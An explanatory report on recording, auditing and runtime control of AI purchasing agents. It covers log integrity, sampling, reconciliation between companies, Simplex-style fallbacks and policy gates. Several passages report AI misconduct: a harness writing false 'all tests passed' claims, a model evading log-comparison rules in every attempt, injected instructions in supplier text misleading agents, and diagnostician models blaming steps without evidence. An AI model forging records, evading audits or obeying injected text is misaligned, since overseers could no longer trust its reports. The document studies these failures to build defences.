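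Security teams have their own formats, such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which standardises the fields in security events from different products. Mishra and Sharad found that OCSF treats delegation as an optional annotation. Formal standards bodies have so far worked mainly on related problems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems but does not define a log format. The IETF drafts on agents standardise tokens and signatures. One draft that Acharya discusses puts a spending limit in a delegation token but leaves how costs are recorded out of scope.

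### Testing which signals matter

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, August 2026) measures how much worse a diagnosis gets when parts of a trace are missing. It uses 312 generated traces of agents updating a ticket, a document or an order. Of these, 96 have no faults. The other 216 form 108 pairs, and in each pair the same fault enters the two traces at different steps.

The faults took effect late. In Alice's case, the assistant might pick the catalogue entry for a marine bearing instead of a standard one. Both entries are valid, so the sub-agent, the supplier and the payment service all do their jobs correctly, and the mistake only shows when somebody compares the delivery with the order. The diagnostician has to trace it back to the assistant's choice.

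Five language models acted as diagnosticians: Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They had to decide whether a fault had occurred, what type it was, which component introduced it and at which step. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient.

With the full trace, the models detected faults almost perfectly. Four found the exact step in 84.7% to 97.2% of cases, and Qwen found it in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry or OpenInference. Detection scores stayed at 99.5% or higher, but no model found the exact step more than 0.5% of the time. Almost 99% of the answers identified the step where the damage appeared instead.

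This shows that a trace can make a failure obvious without showing where it began. It doesn't show that either standard is useless for diagnosis, or that one is better. Both reduced versions contained the same narrow set of fields, and a company that switched on OpenTelemetry's optional message content would record more.

In a second experiment, the researchers sorted the contents of a trace into seven groups and removed one group at a time. They used 216 of the traces, of which 144 had faults.

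| Signals removed | Faults traced to the right step (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content: which reference the agent chose | 0% |
| Provenance: what each reference stands for, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier evidence: expected and actual results | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status and error messages | 41.0–100% |
| Parent links and handoffs | 56.2–100% |
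| Tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |

Removing the decision from the traces reduced accuracy the most. Part of that drop is built into the test, because without the decision the two traces in a pair are identical and no diagnostician could get more than half of them right. The models got none right, since 98.1% of their answers identified the step where the wrong reference took effect.

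Identity, the seventh group, also mattered a great deal. With only identity, decisions, provenance and verifier evidence, the models found the right step in 86.1% to 100% of cases. Without identity, they found it in 5.6% to 61.8%. Four of the five models did as well or better without tool inputs and state changes, possibly because those details drew attention to later steps.

Removing parent links had a small effect, but the order of the steps stayed visible throughout the experiment and every trace was complete. The result is therefore weak evidence about a case like Alice's, in which half of the record is in a different trace at another company.

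Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of identical traces with different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these traces contained a lot of other detail, Claude Opus 5 still blamed a specific step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek and Qwen in all of them. Telling the models to rule out other origins first reduced these errors by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for Claude and the two GPT models, but made no difference for DeepSeek and Qwen. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often when an answer was available, in 34.0% of such cases instead of 24.3%. A company that asks a model to explain Alice's €6,200 payment could therefore get an answer that confidently blames a step without support from the log.

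The pattern held on 216 new traces from the same generator and, for one model, on a small set with a different kind of fault. The models did much worse on real failures. On 218 public traces from three existing agent systems, they found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with full content, and in none when the researchers blanked the content out. The percentages from the synthetic traces are best used to rank signals, because an investigator could not expect such accuracy in practice.

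### Recording content or only metadata

A company can record what its agents read and wrote, or only metadata such as names, timings and token counts. OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts, instructions or message history unless a developer switches them on. This default protects privacy, because Alice's prompts might contain supplier prices, colleagues' names or a password pasted in by mistake.

The finance department would learn little from metadata alone. It would show that the supplier's agent requested a payment at 41.0 seconds, but not the amount, €6,200, which is in the body of the request. *Five Primitives* similarly argues that the important questions about permissions usually concern the recipient, the amount or the type of record, which a log of the services an agent contacted doesn't show. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can, in general,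 faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasons afterwards from the state its software saved.

The results from TelemetrySuffBench suggest a compromise, because the decision in that test was a small piece of data (the reference the agent had chosen) rather than a long transcript. The manufacturer could record the chosen part number, supplier, price, limit and policy result as separate fields, and keep full prompts in a restricted store that deletes them sooner. Mishra and Sharad's gateway similarly reduces each action to a verb (read, write, share or invoke), with optional labels for the sensitivity of the resource and whether it went outside the company. Their scheme would record that the sub-agent shared a confidential document with an outsider, without storing the document itself.

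Structured fields record only the facts that somebody thought to include. If a hidden instruction in a quotation misled the sub-agent, the quotation's text may be the only evidence, and a collector that strips message content would have removed it before storage.

### What sampling does to evidence

Busy systems produce so many spans that companies often keep only a sample. This does little harm when they are looking for slow services, because one slow request resembles the next, but an investigator looking into a particular payment may find that its spans were not kept.

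With head sampling, software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. The traceparent header carries the decision so that later programs can follow it. The decision can't depend on anything that happens later in the trace. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that an agent span should have from the start, if it has them at all: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of them would distinguish Alice's order from a request to summarise an email.

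A broken trace makes the odds worse. If the manufacturer and the supplier each keep 10% of their traces and decide independently, the chance that both halves of Alice's order survive is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

With tail sampling, a collector waits until each trace is finished, then keeps those that look important, such as traces with errors. This would miss the €6,200 payment if every program reported success, and it would also miss the supplier that adds 2% to each invoice. If the collector instead keeps a random 10% of traces, the chance of keeping none from twelve monthly orders is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

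The manufacturer can avoid this by exempting payments, approvals, new delegations and policy checks from sampling. These events are rare compared with model calls, so keeping all of them adds little data. For all other events, a missing span could mean that the agent did nothing, that the sampler dropped the record or that somebody suppressed it.

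## How to tell whether a record is genuine and complete

When the finance department receives the sub-agent's log, somebody may have changed an entry, for instance from €6,200 to €4,900, or an event may be missing. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it includes every relevant event. Cryptography protects integrity well but does much less for completeness, so a log can pass every cryptographic check with half of the payments missing.

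A log entry can lack details an investigator needs, such as the amount of a payment. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that are preserved for each action.

### Hash chains

A hash function, H, produces a fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

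h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ entry n)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here is a three-entry log from Alice's order, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| n | Entry | h(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent requests a price for 400 bearings | 5b0e |
| 2 | Supplier's agent offers €6,200 | 91c4 |
| 3 | Sub-agent accepts the offer | d7a2 |

Suppose someone changes the offer in entry 2 to €4,900. An auditor who recalculates h(2) from the new text gets 08f3, which doesn't match the recorded 91c4. If the forger replaces 91c4 with 08f3, the auditor's h(3) becomes 6e19 instead of d7a2. To hide the edit, the forger therefore has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

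A computer can recompute the fingerprints very quickly after an entry is changed, so the chain protects the log only if someone else already holds a later fingerprint. If the supplier received d7a2 on the day of the order, it can prove any later rewriting of the three entries by the manufacturer. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

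### Signatures, Merkle trees and anchoring

A digital signature stops outsiders from recalculating the chain. If the recorder signs each fingerprint with a private key, a forger without the key can change the text but can't produce matching signatures. Anyone who holds the key can still change the text and sign the new fingerprints.

A Merkle tree makes it possible to prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. For four entries:

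left = H(H(entry 1) ‖ H(entry 2))

right = H(H(entry 3) ‖ H(entry 4))

root = H(left ‖ right)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the manufacturer gives the supplier entry 2, H(entry 1) and "right". The supplier recalculates the root from these and compares it with the root it already has. A proof needs about 10 extra fingerprints for a log of a thousand entries and about 20 for a million. The supplier never reads the manufacturer's other orders.

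Anchoring means giving the latest root to an independent party, such as a timestamping service, a transparency log (a public append-only list) or a blockchain. After that, even the keyholder can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. Anchoring also exposes a fork, in which the manufacturer keeps two valid chains and shows one to the supplier and the other to its auditor.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) present a prototype that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring. To test it, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows the share of changes detected as they added each layer.

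| Change | Hash chain | Plus Merkle trees | Plus anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain failed to detect edits and deletions only at the last entry. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before it, so the last entry's fingerprint isn't stored in the chain until another entry is added. The Merkle layer detected these changes because the recorder had already sealed the whole batch. These percentages mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts.

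Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The extra time is negligible beside a model call that takes seconds. About one event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder was sealing a batch and preparing to anchor it. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor needs but assumed the fees. Nearly all of the workload was synthetic, although five real traces with 38 events in total gave a similar pattern.

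Batch size determines how much an attacker can rewrite. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of entries for which no outsider has a root. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries can't be trusted, and anchoring preserves only the history from before the attack. The manufacturer must also keep the entries, since a root can't restore lost entries.

Few companies need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party, but say that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits. They did not test the alternatives. Alice's employer and its regular suppliers could name a timestamping service in their existing contracts.

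### Events that nobody recorded

Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach it but can't tell whether others went elsewhere. Every method above has this limit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves it using two possible histories.

Suppose the manufacturer claims that every payment its agents made in October had a valid approval, and the only evidence is the agents' own log. In history 1, the agents made payments a and b, both approved. In history 2, they made a, b and an unapproved payment c, and left c out of the log. The log contains a and b in both histories:

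log(history 1) = log(history 2)

An auditor who applies a rule to this log alone must reach the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Hashes, signatures and anchored roots make no difference because the recorder calculates them from the same two entries.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them. If it could also invent them, the log would be even weaker evidence, so the conclusion would still hold. They also assume that independent parties record accurately. This second assumption matters more because the remedy depends on it.

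A claim that every payment was approved takes far less evidence to refute than to support. A single payment with no logged approval is enough to refute it, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record in which any unapproved payment would have appeared.

In a teaching example invented by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log is signed, chained and valid. It lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The discrepancy is evidence that something is wrong, but not yet that the agent broke a rule. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often such gaps occur.

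*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes evidence that is "complete by construction" because the system produces a record for every decision it makes. The evidence can be complete for actions that pass through the system. But if a sub-agent can reach a payment service by another route, the system makes no decision about payments made that way and doesn't record them.

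### The 28 false logs

In *Hearsay* (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, Dai, Yang and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would expose false logs from a working agent. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages to the model and calls tools for it. They gave aider, a harness for programming tasks, a hash chain over its own log and made it record falsehoods. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified all 28 logs.

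The researchers also kept a ledger that the harness didn't write. A relay copied all traffic between the harness and the model, and a separate recorder noted every program started and every file changed. Software then compared the ledger with the log, counting anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as a fabrication. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

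Neither result is surprising, because the harness calculated its hashes after selecting what to write, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Harder tests provide better evidence that the method works. In one, the researchers fixed every comparison rule before collecting 84 runs with a different vendor's model, then altered copies of the finished logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. One of the two alterations it missed changed a test result from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last output of a run, which the harness never sends to the model.

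An earlier set gave 109 of 115, but the comparison also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the data. A model that had read the rules got around them by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. All 35 such attempts succeeded. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

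A harness can also give the model false test results. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change failing results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so the copied model traffic also contained the false results. The program recorder still had the test's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result.

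Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or similar reasons, tool calls were missing from 19 of its 28 logs in the 84-run set. Dai and colleagues also used a language model to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

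Reading a log closely is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Two of the AI models tested as readers each identified 49% of the altered logs. A third identified 85%, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine logs as altered. Panels of three people identified 37% of the altered logs.

The experiments covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes. They also assume that the harness cannot bypass the relay or write to the ledger, and that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check the last assumption, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched. If the supplier suspected the manufacturer of rewriting both its log and its ledger, the model provider's copies could provide evidence outside the manufacturer's control.

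### Records lost under load

Jing built a system that checks an agent's commands before they run and writes each decision to a ledger. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that the ledger was complete when the system handled one command at a time. When several processes wrote to it at once, entries disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
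| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing also found 12 torn lines, or entries damaged by a collision. The software that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without warning, so an auditor would not have known that anything was missing. If the manufacturer added hashes only after such losses, the surviving entries would still form a valid chain.

The repair adds a lock that lets only one process write at a time, and makes each process wait until its entry is on the disk. With these changes, Jing measured no losses with up to eight writers, over five repetitions for each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Agent Flight Recorder avoids such collisions by sending all events through a single writer.

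A growing ledger can also slow the agent if the system has to search it before approving an action. In a ledger of 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the file reduced this to less than one millisecond. The tests ran on one Windows machine, so the loss rates are weak evidence about other systems, but they are a good reason to test a ledger with as many simultaneous agents as will use it.

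### Where to record

An agent's own report is the least complete record of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that, on average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, because reports are meant to be short and the median session contained 59 actions. But an investigator can't reconstruct a session from its report.

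Every other recording point sees something different, and a different party could falsify it.

| Recording point | What it can see | What it can miss | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task as the agent describes it | Most individual actions | The agent, or an attacker who hijacks it |
| Harness | Model replies, tool calls and local file changes | Messages it rejects, and actions by other programs | Whoever controls the harness |
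| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, including amounts and recipients | Local actions, and requests by another route | The gateway's administrator |
| Receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did | The agent's instructions, and its dealings with others | The service's operator |
| Protected hardware | Actions that need a key held in the hardware | Actions that need no key | Someone who extracts or misuses the key |

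The gateway is usually the best place for the manufacturer to start, because the manufacturer can route every outgoing payment request through it. A gateway record is independent only if the people who run the agents can't edit it. If one administrator manages both the gateway and the agents, matching logs from the two are little better as evidence than a single log.

The payment service has the most direct evidence of what happened to the money. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue receipts for agents' actions. The service checks the agent's token, carries out or refuses the action, then signs a receipt that only the agent's owner can decrypt and submits it to a transparency log. The owner can later search that log with a fingerprint of the token and find payments that the agent left out of its own records. The search would miss a payment made with a token the owner doesn't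 know about, and the owner still has to rely on the service to issue receipts honestly.

Hardware can protect the recorder from the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a hardware-bound recorder that must sign every call for which the agent needs a credential. It logs each call as it signs or refuses it, and sends the latest fingerprint of its hash chain with each signed call, so every service that receives one holds evidence about the log. The recorder also issues a signed "heartbeat" at regular intervals, which shows when it has stopped. An administrator can still switch it off, but this leaves a visible gap. File edits and other local actions need no credential, so the recorder relies on the harness to report them and labels those entries as reported by the harness.

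Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway on attested hardware so that outsiders can check that its program is unmodified. This would make it harder to secretly switch off recording, but it couldn't rule out a route around the gateway.

### Comparing the manufacturer's and the supplier's records

Reconciliation means matching two parties' records and explaining any differences, as a company does when it checks its accounts against its bank statement. The manufacturer and the supplier would first agree on what identifies an order and which details must match. Each would then export its entries for the same period, with proof that they belong to an anchored log.

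Let M be the set of orders in the manufacturer's log and S the set in the supplier's. Software looks for orders in M but not in S, orders in S but not in M, and orders in both whose details differ. An invented October might produce these results:

| Order | Manufacturer's log | Supplier's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | 400 bearings, €4,960 | 400 bearings, €6,200 | The price changed after acceptance, or one log is wrong |
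| 7738 | 60 pairs of gloves, €310 | No entry | The order never arrived, or the supplier left it out |
| 7745 | No entry | 200 bearings, €2,480 | The sub-agent left it out, an impostor ordered it, or the supplier invented it |

The comparison shows where to investigate, but it doesn't establish whose log is right. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) explains that the companies need evidence suited to each dispute. If the supplier denies having quoted €4,960, the manufacturer needs the quotation signed by the supplier. If the supplier denies receiving order 7738, the manufacturer needs a receipt signed by the supplier, because the manufacturer's own log entry shows only that it recorded sending the order. For order 7745, the supplier should be able to produce the delegation chain that authorised it.

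A company's signature on its own log is weaker evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the record of what its own agents did. It notes that the signature commits the company to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened.

Agents could prevent many discrepancies by comparing terms before they record them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a buyer's agent listed a contract's length, monthly commitment and discount, and told the seller's agent that it would not file figures that differed from the seller's copy. In a security investigation in the same paper, one agent withheld an entry that another needed, and their accounts could not be reconciled.

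If the agents confirm terms in advance, their two records are no longer independent. If the sub-agent misreads €6,200 as €4,960 and the supplier's agent copies the figure, the logs will match even though both are wrong. The companies should therefore also compare the logs with the payment service's record of the debit, which would show the error.

Matching records are most convincing when the parties have opposing interests. The manufacturer wants a low price and the supplier a high one, so neither has a reason to accept an error in the other's favour. That protection disappears if the manufacturer's buyer agrees with the supplier to pay €6,200 for bearings worth €3,000 and share the extra €3,200. Both companies' logs would match the payment, and the fraud would show up only if somebody compared the price with other suppliers' quotations.

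## How agents are checked and stopped while they run

Comparing the companies' logs would expose the €6,200 payment, but only after the money had left the manufacturer's account. Runtime assurance is meant to stop such a payment before it goes through. Engineers first applied the idea to machines, whose limits are much easier to state than those of a purchasing agent.

### The Simplex architecture

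The Simplex architecture lets engineers run an advanced controller that they can't fully trust. It pairs this controller with a simpler one that they can verify. A monitor watches the machine, and a switching rule determines which controller operates it.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to a balancing pendulum and a small rover, both of which used AI components. For the pendulum, it works roughly like this:

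1. Engineers use the equations of motion to calculate a recoverable region, the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can still bring the pole upright.
2. The AI controller runs the pendulum by default.
3. The monitor keeps checking whether the pendulum is inside the region.
4. If the pendulum gets too close to the edge, the monitor disconnects the AI controller and the simple one takes over.
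5. Once it is safe, the monitor can hand control back.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the pole is falling, while that controller can still keep it upright. The limit for switching therefore depends on what the simple controller can do.

The rover's surroundings were too complicated for such equations, so Nesti and colleagues used a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles. They ran the monitor and the simple controller in an isolated part of the same computer so that an attack on the AI software couldn't disable them. The fallback prevented faults on both machines.

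### From machines to purchasing agents

Simplex suits language models in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the advanced component. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable. But a separate checker doesn't by itself provide Simplex's guarantees. In ADMITBench, an independent evaluator accepts or rejects the actions that a language model proposes for industrial plants, and the paper explicitly claims no formal safety guarantee.

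The guarantee depends on knowing the recoverable region, but a negotiation has no equations of motion from which to calculate one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware, and treats how to adapt such safety methods as an open question. The manufacturer can still set an envelope like the rover's, with at most €5,000, 400 bearings and a list of approved suppliers, but it can't define "a fair price" or "what Alice meant" as precisely.

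*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor intended to approximate a recoverable region more closely. It estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold that the user sets. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds of delay for robots and similar agents, and about 100 milliseconds in driving scenarios. A purchasing agent could tolerate either delay, but its owner would first need enough records of past purchases to estimate the probabilities.

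Purchases are also harder to reverse. A payment moves all the money at once, whereas the pendulum's controller sends a stream of small commands, each of which can correct the one before. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change cloud systems. Safety shields usually guard controllers that act continuously, while the paper's gate checks a single proposed change before it takes effect. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its assessment of whether the change is right remains probabilistic.

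Finally, stopping an agent may not be safe. A rover can usually halt where it is, but if the manufacturer halts the sub-agent after the supplier has accepted the order and before payment, the manufacturer still owes the money and the bearings may not arrive. A better fallback would be a short script that lists what the sub-agent has ordered, cancels what it still can and passes the rest to Alice. The manufacturer could verify the script, but not whether the supplier would accept the cancellation.

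Simplex therefore remains better suited to physical machines, including those that use language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses Simplex as the runtime layer of its design for such vehicles and robots.

### The argument for three layers

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argued that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

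| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | It rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours |
| Operational | Once the sensors have reported | It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | While the robot moves | It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If the layer's assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. For instance, the functional layer can guarantee collision avoidance only if the operational layer has kept the robot in conditions that engineers tested it for.

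The chance that all three guarantees hold is:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. If engineers know only how often each layer succeeds separately (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92), they can still calculate a minimum:

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This minimum holds even if the layers tend to fail together. The system also can't be safer than its weakest layer, so improving the other two can't make up for a poor one.

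Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the chance of two layers failing together to the minimum, and the paper presents the result, 0.830, as a lower bound. But the paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826, and a lower bound can't exceed the exact value. The formula actually gives an upper bound, because it ignores the case in which all three layers fail. The paper also presents 0.857 as exact, so the example's figures can't all describe the same robot. These errors don't affect the argument about timing, but the numbers aren't reliable evidence of how safe such a design would be.

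The timing argument is sound, because a check made before the robot sets out can't account for who will be in the corridor. The claim that three layers are necessary is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could make all three checks at the right times, but they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so their conclusion depends partly on how one counts layers. Their better reason for keeping the layers separate is that outsiders can then test and audit each one.

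The three stages also fit a robot better than a purchasing agent. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of access-control methods, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user delegates authority. Alice's sub-agent learns the price and the supplier only during the task, so no check beforehand could approve its whole plan. Each new call needs its own check of the rules and the current facts. The functional layer, which corrects movement continuously, has no obvious equivalent in a purchase.

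Bensalem and colleagues identify two larger gaps. Nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones and several layers may share a language model and so fail together. The framework also covers only a single agent. The user layer checks one person's request, not messages from other agents, so the supplier's agent could mislead Alice's sub-agent without breaking any contract. The researchers suggest adding a layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a verified person.

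### How a request is checked

Most systems for software agents use a simpler arrangement than Simplex. They separate the policy enforcement point, which holds up an action until it has an answer, from the policy decision point, which applies the rules. If the sub-agent tries to pay €5,300, the check might run as follows:

1. The sub-agent proposes the payment.
2. The manufacturer's gateway, which is the enforcement point, intercepts the request before it reaches the payment service.
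3. The gateway sends the decision point the agent's identity, the action, the order and the amount.
4. The decision point compares these with the rules and Alice's limit.
5. It answers with allow, deny, restrict or ask a human. A restriction might permit the order without express freight.
6. The gateway carries out the answer and records it.

Until recently, each product had its own format for steps 3 and 5. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* gives the example that an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, a widely used decision engine, can't work with a decision point based on the older XACML standard. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has standardised the exchange, and the foundation's members approved version 1.0 in January, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A request might look like this,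 with invented values:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "sourcing-agent-42" },
  "action": { "name": "pay" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7731" },
  "context": { "amount": "5300.00", "currency": "EUR", "for": "alice" }
}
```

The answer might be:

```json
{ "decision": false, "context": { "next_step": "ask_alice" } }
```

Neither component needs to know how the other works, as the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* explains. The decision itself is only allow or deny, but according to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, extra data in the answer can require the user to log in again or tell the enforcement point to hide certain fields. An enforcement point that didn't understand these instructions might treat "allow, but hide the price" as a plain "allow", so it is safer to answer "deny" until someone has met the condition. The standard also leaves the rules to each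 company, so the supplier's decision point could understand the request above and still apply a different limit.

Rules can also lose their meaning before they reach the enforcement point. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets the agent write to anyone. They state the requirement as:

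α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E is every effect those controls let through, and α translates these effects into the policy's terms. The formula means the controls must not let through anything the policy forbids. They may block some permitted actions, which prevents some of the company's useful work but doesn't exceed the user's permission.

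Enforcement also works only on requests that pass through the enforcement point. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide MCP tools. Both can catch actions that a check inside the agent's own software would miss, but someone must define which web requests count as "buying something". Large vendors have begun to sell such controls. In *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, Jadhav (2026) reports that Nvidia's platform combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring.

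### Rules over a whole sequence

A rule that examines one call at a time can miss a breach that builds up over several. The sub-agent could reach €6,200 without ever making a call above €5,000:

| Call | Amount | Limit of €5,000 per call | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 bearings | €4,720 | Allow | €4,720 |
| Add express freight | €880 | Allow | €5,600 |
| Add a handling charge | €600 | Allow | €6,200 |

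If aₜ is the call at step t, a single-call rule makes its decision from that call alone:

decision = f(aₜ)

A sequence rule uses everything up to that point:

decision = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ)

A sequence rule that limits the total would refuse the express freight, because the order would then cost €5,600.

The order of calls can matter as much as their sum. Suppose the sub-agent reads a supplier's quotation and then changes the bank account for the payment. The manufacturer may allow each action separately, since agents have to read quotations and suppliers do change banks. But when the change comes straight after the agent reads the quotation, an instruction hidden in that outside text could have caused it. A sequence rule can require a person to confirm the new account before the manufacturer pays.

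Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check such histories. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of agents' interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of tool calls and how values pass between them. These systems can enforce a rule only on calls the monitor observes. If the supplier's agent added the handling charge on its own system, the manufacturer's monitor would still show a total of €5,600. The monitor also has to link all three calls to Alice's order and not to another buyer's.

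### Where each rule belongs

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) places checks at four points. A pre-action gate applies rules that software can evaluate from the proposed action and the current state, such as a payment limit. An action-time monitor can interrupt a running action, for example when its cost grows too high. A post-action auditor compares the situation before and after an action, so it can't prevent that action but can prevent the next one. An escalation router sends difficult cases to a person.

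Besanson places firm limits at the gate because a penalty may not deter an agent that maximises its expected reward. Suppose an action earns the agent a reward G but has a probability ε of breaking a rule, which carries a penalty M. The agent gains on average whenever:

ε < G / (G + M)

If an agent could save €100 and the penalty is equivalent to €10,000, the threshold is 100/10,100, or about 1%, so the agent would still accept a 0.5% risk of breaking the rule. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never to zero, whereas a gate removes the option of breaking the rule.

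He also objects to checks that call another language model, because its answers can be as unpredictable as the behaviour they are meant to limit. This objection would also apply to automated reviewers such as Anthropic's. But fixed rules can't determine whether an action matches what the user wanted. A company could use fixed rules to check amounts and recipients and a model to assess intent, provided the model can't override the rules.

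Besanson tested the design on 1,000 simulated purchase orders and repeated the test 50 times. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and new suppliers needed a review. The system also had to slow down once spending within 24 hours reached €475,000. The table gives the average number of breaches per 1,000 orders.

| Method | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Orders over the 24-hour threshold |
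|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 |
| Ordinary policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |

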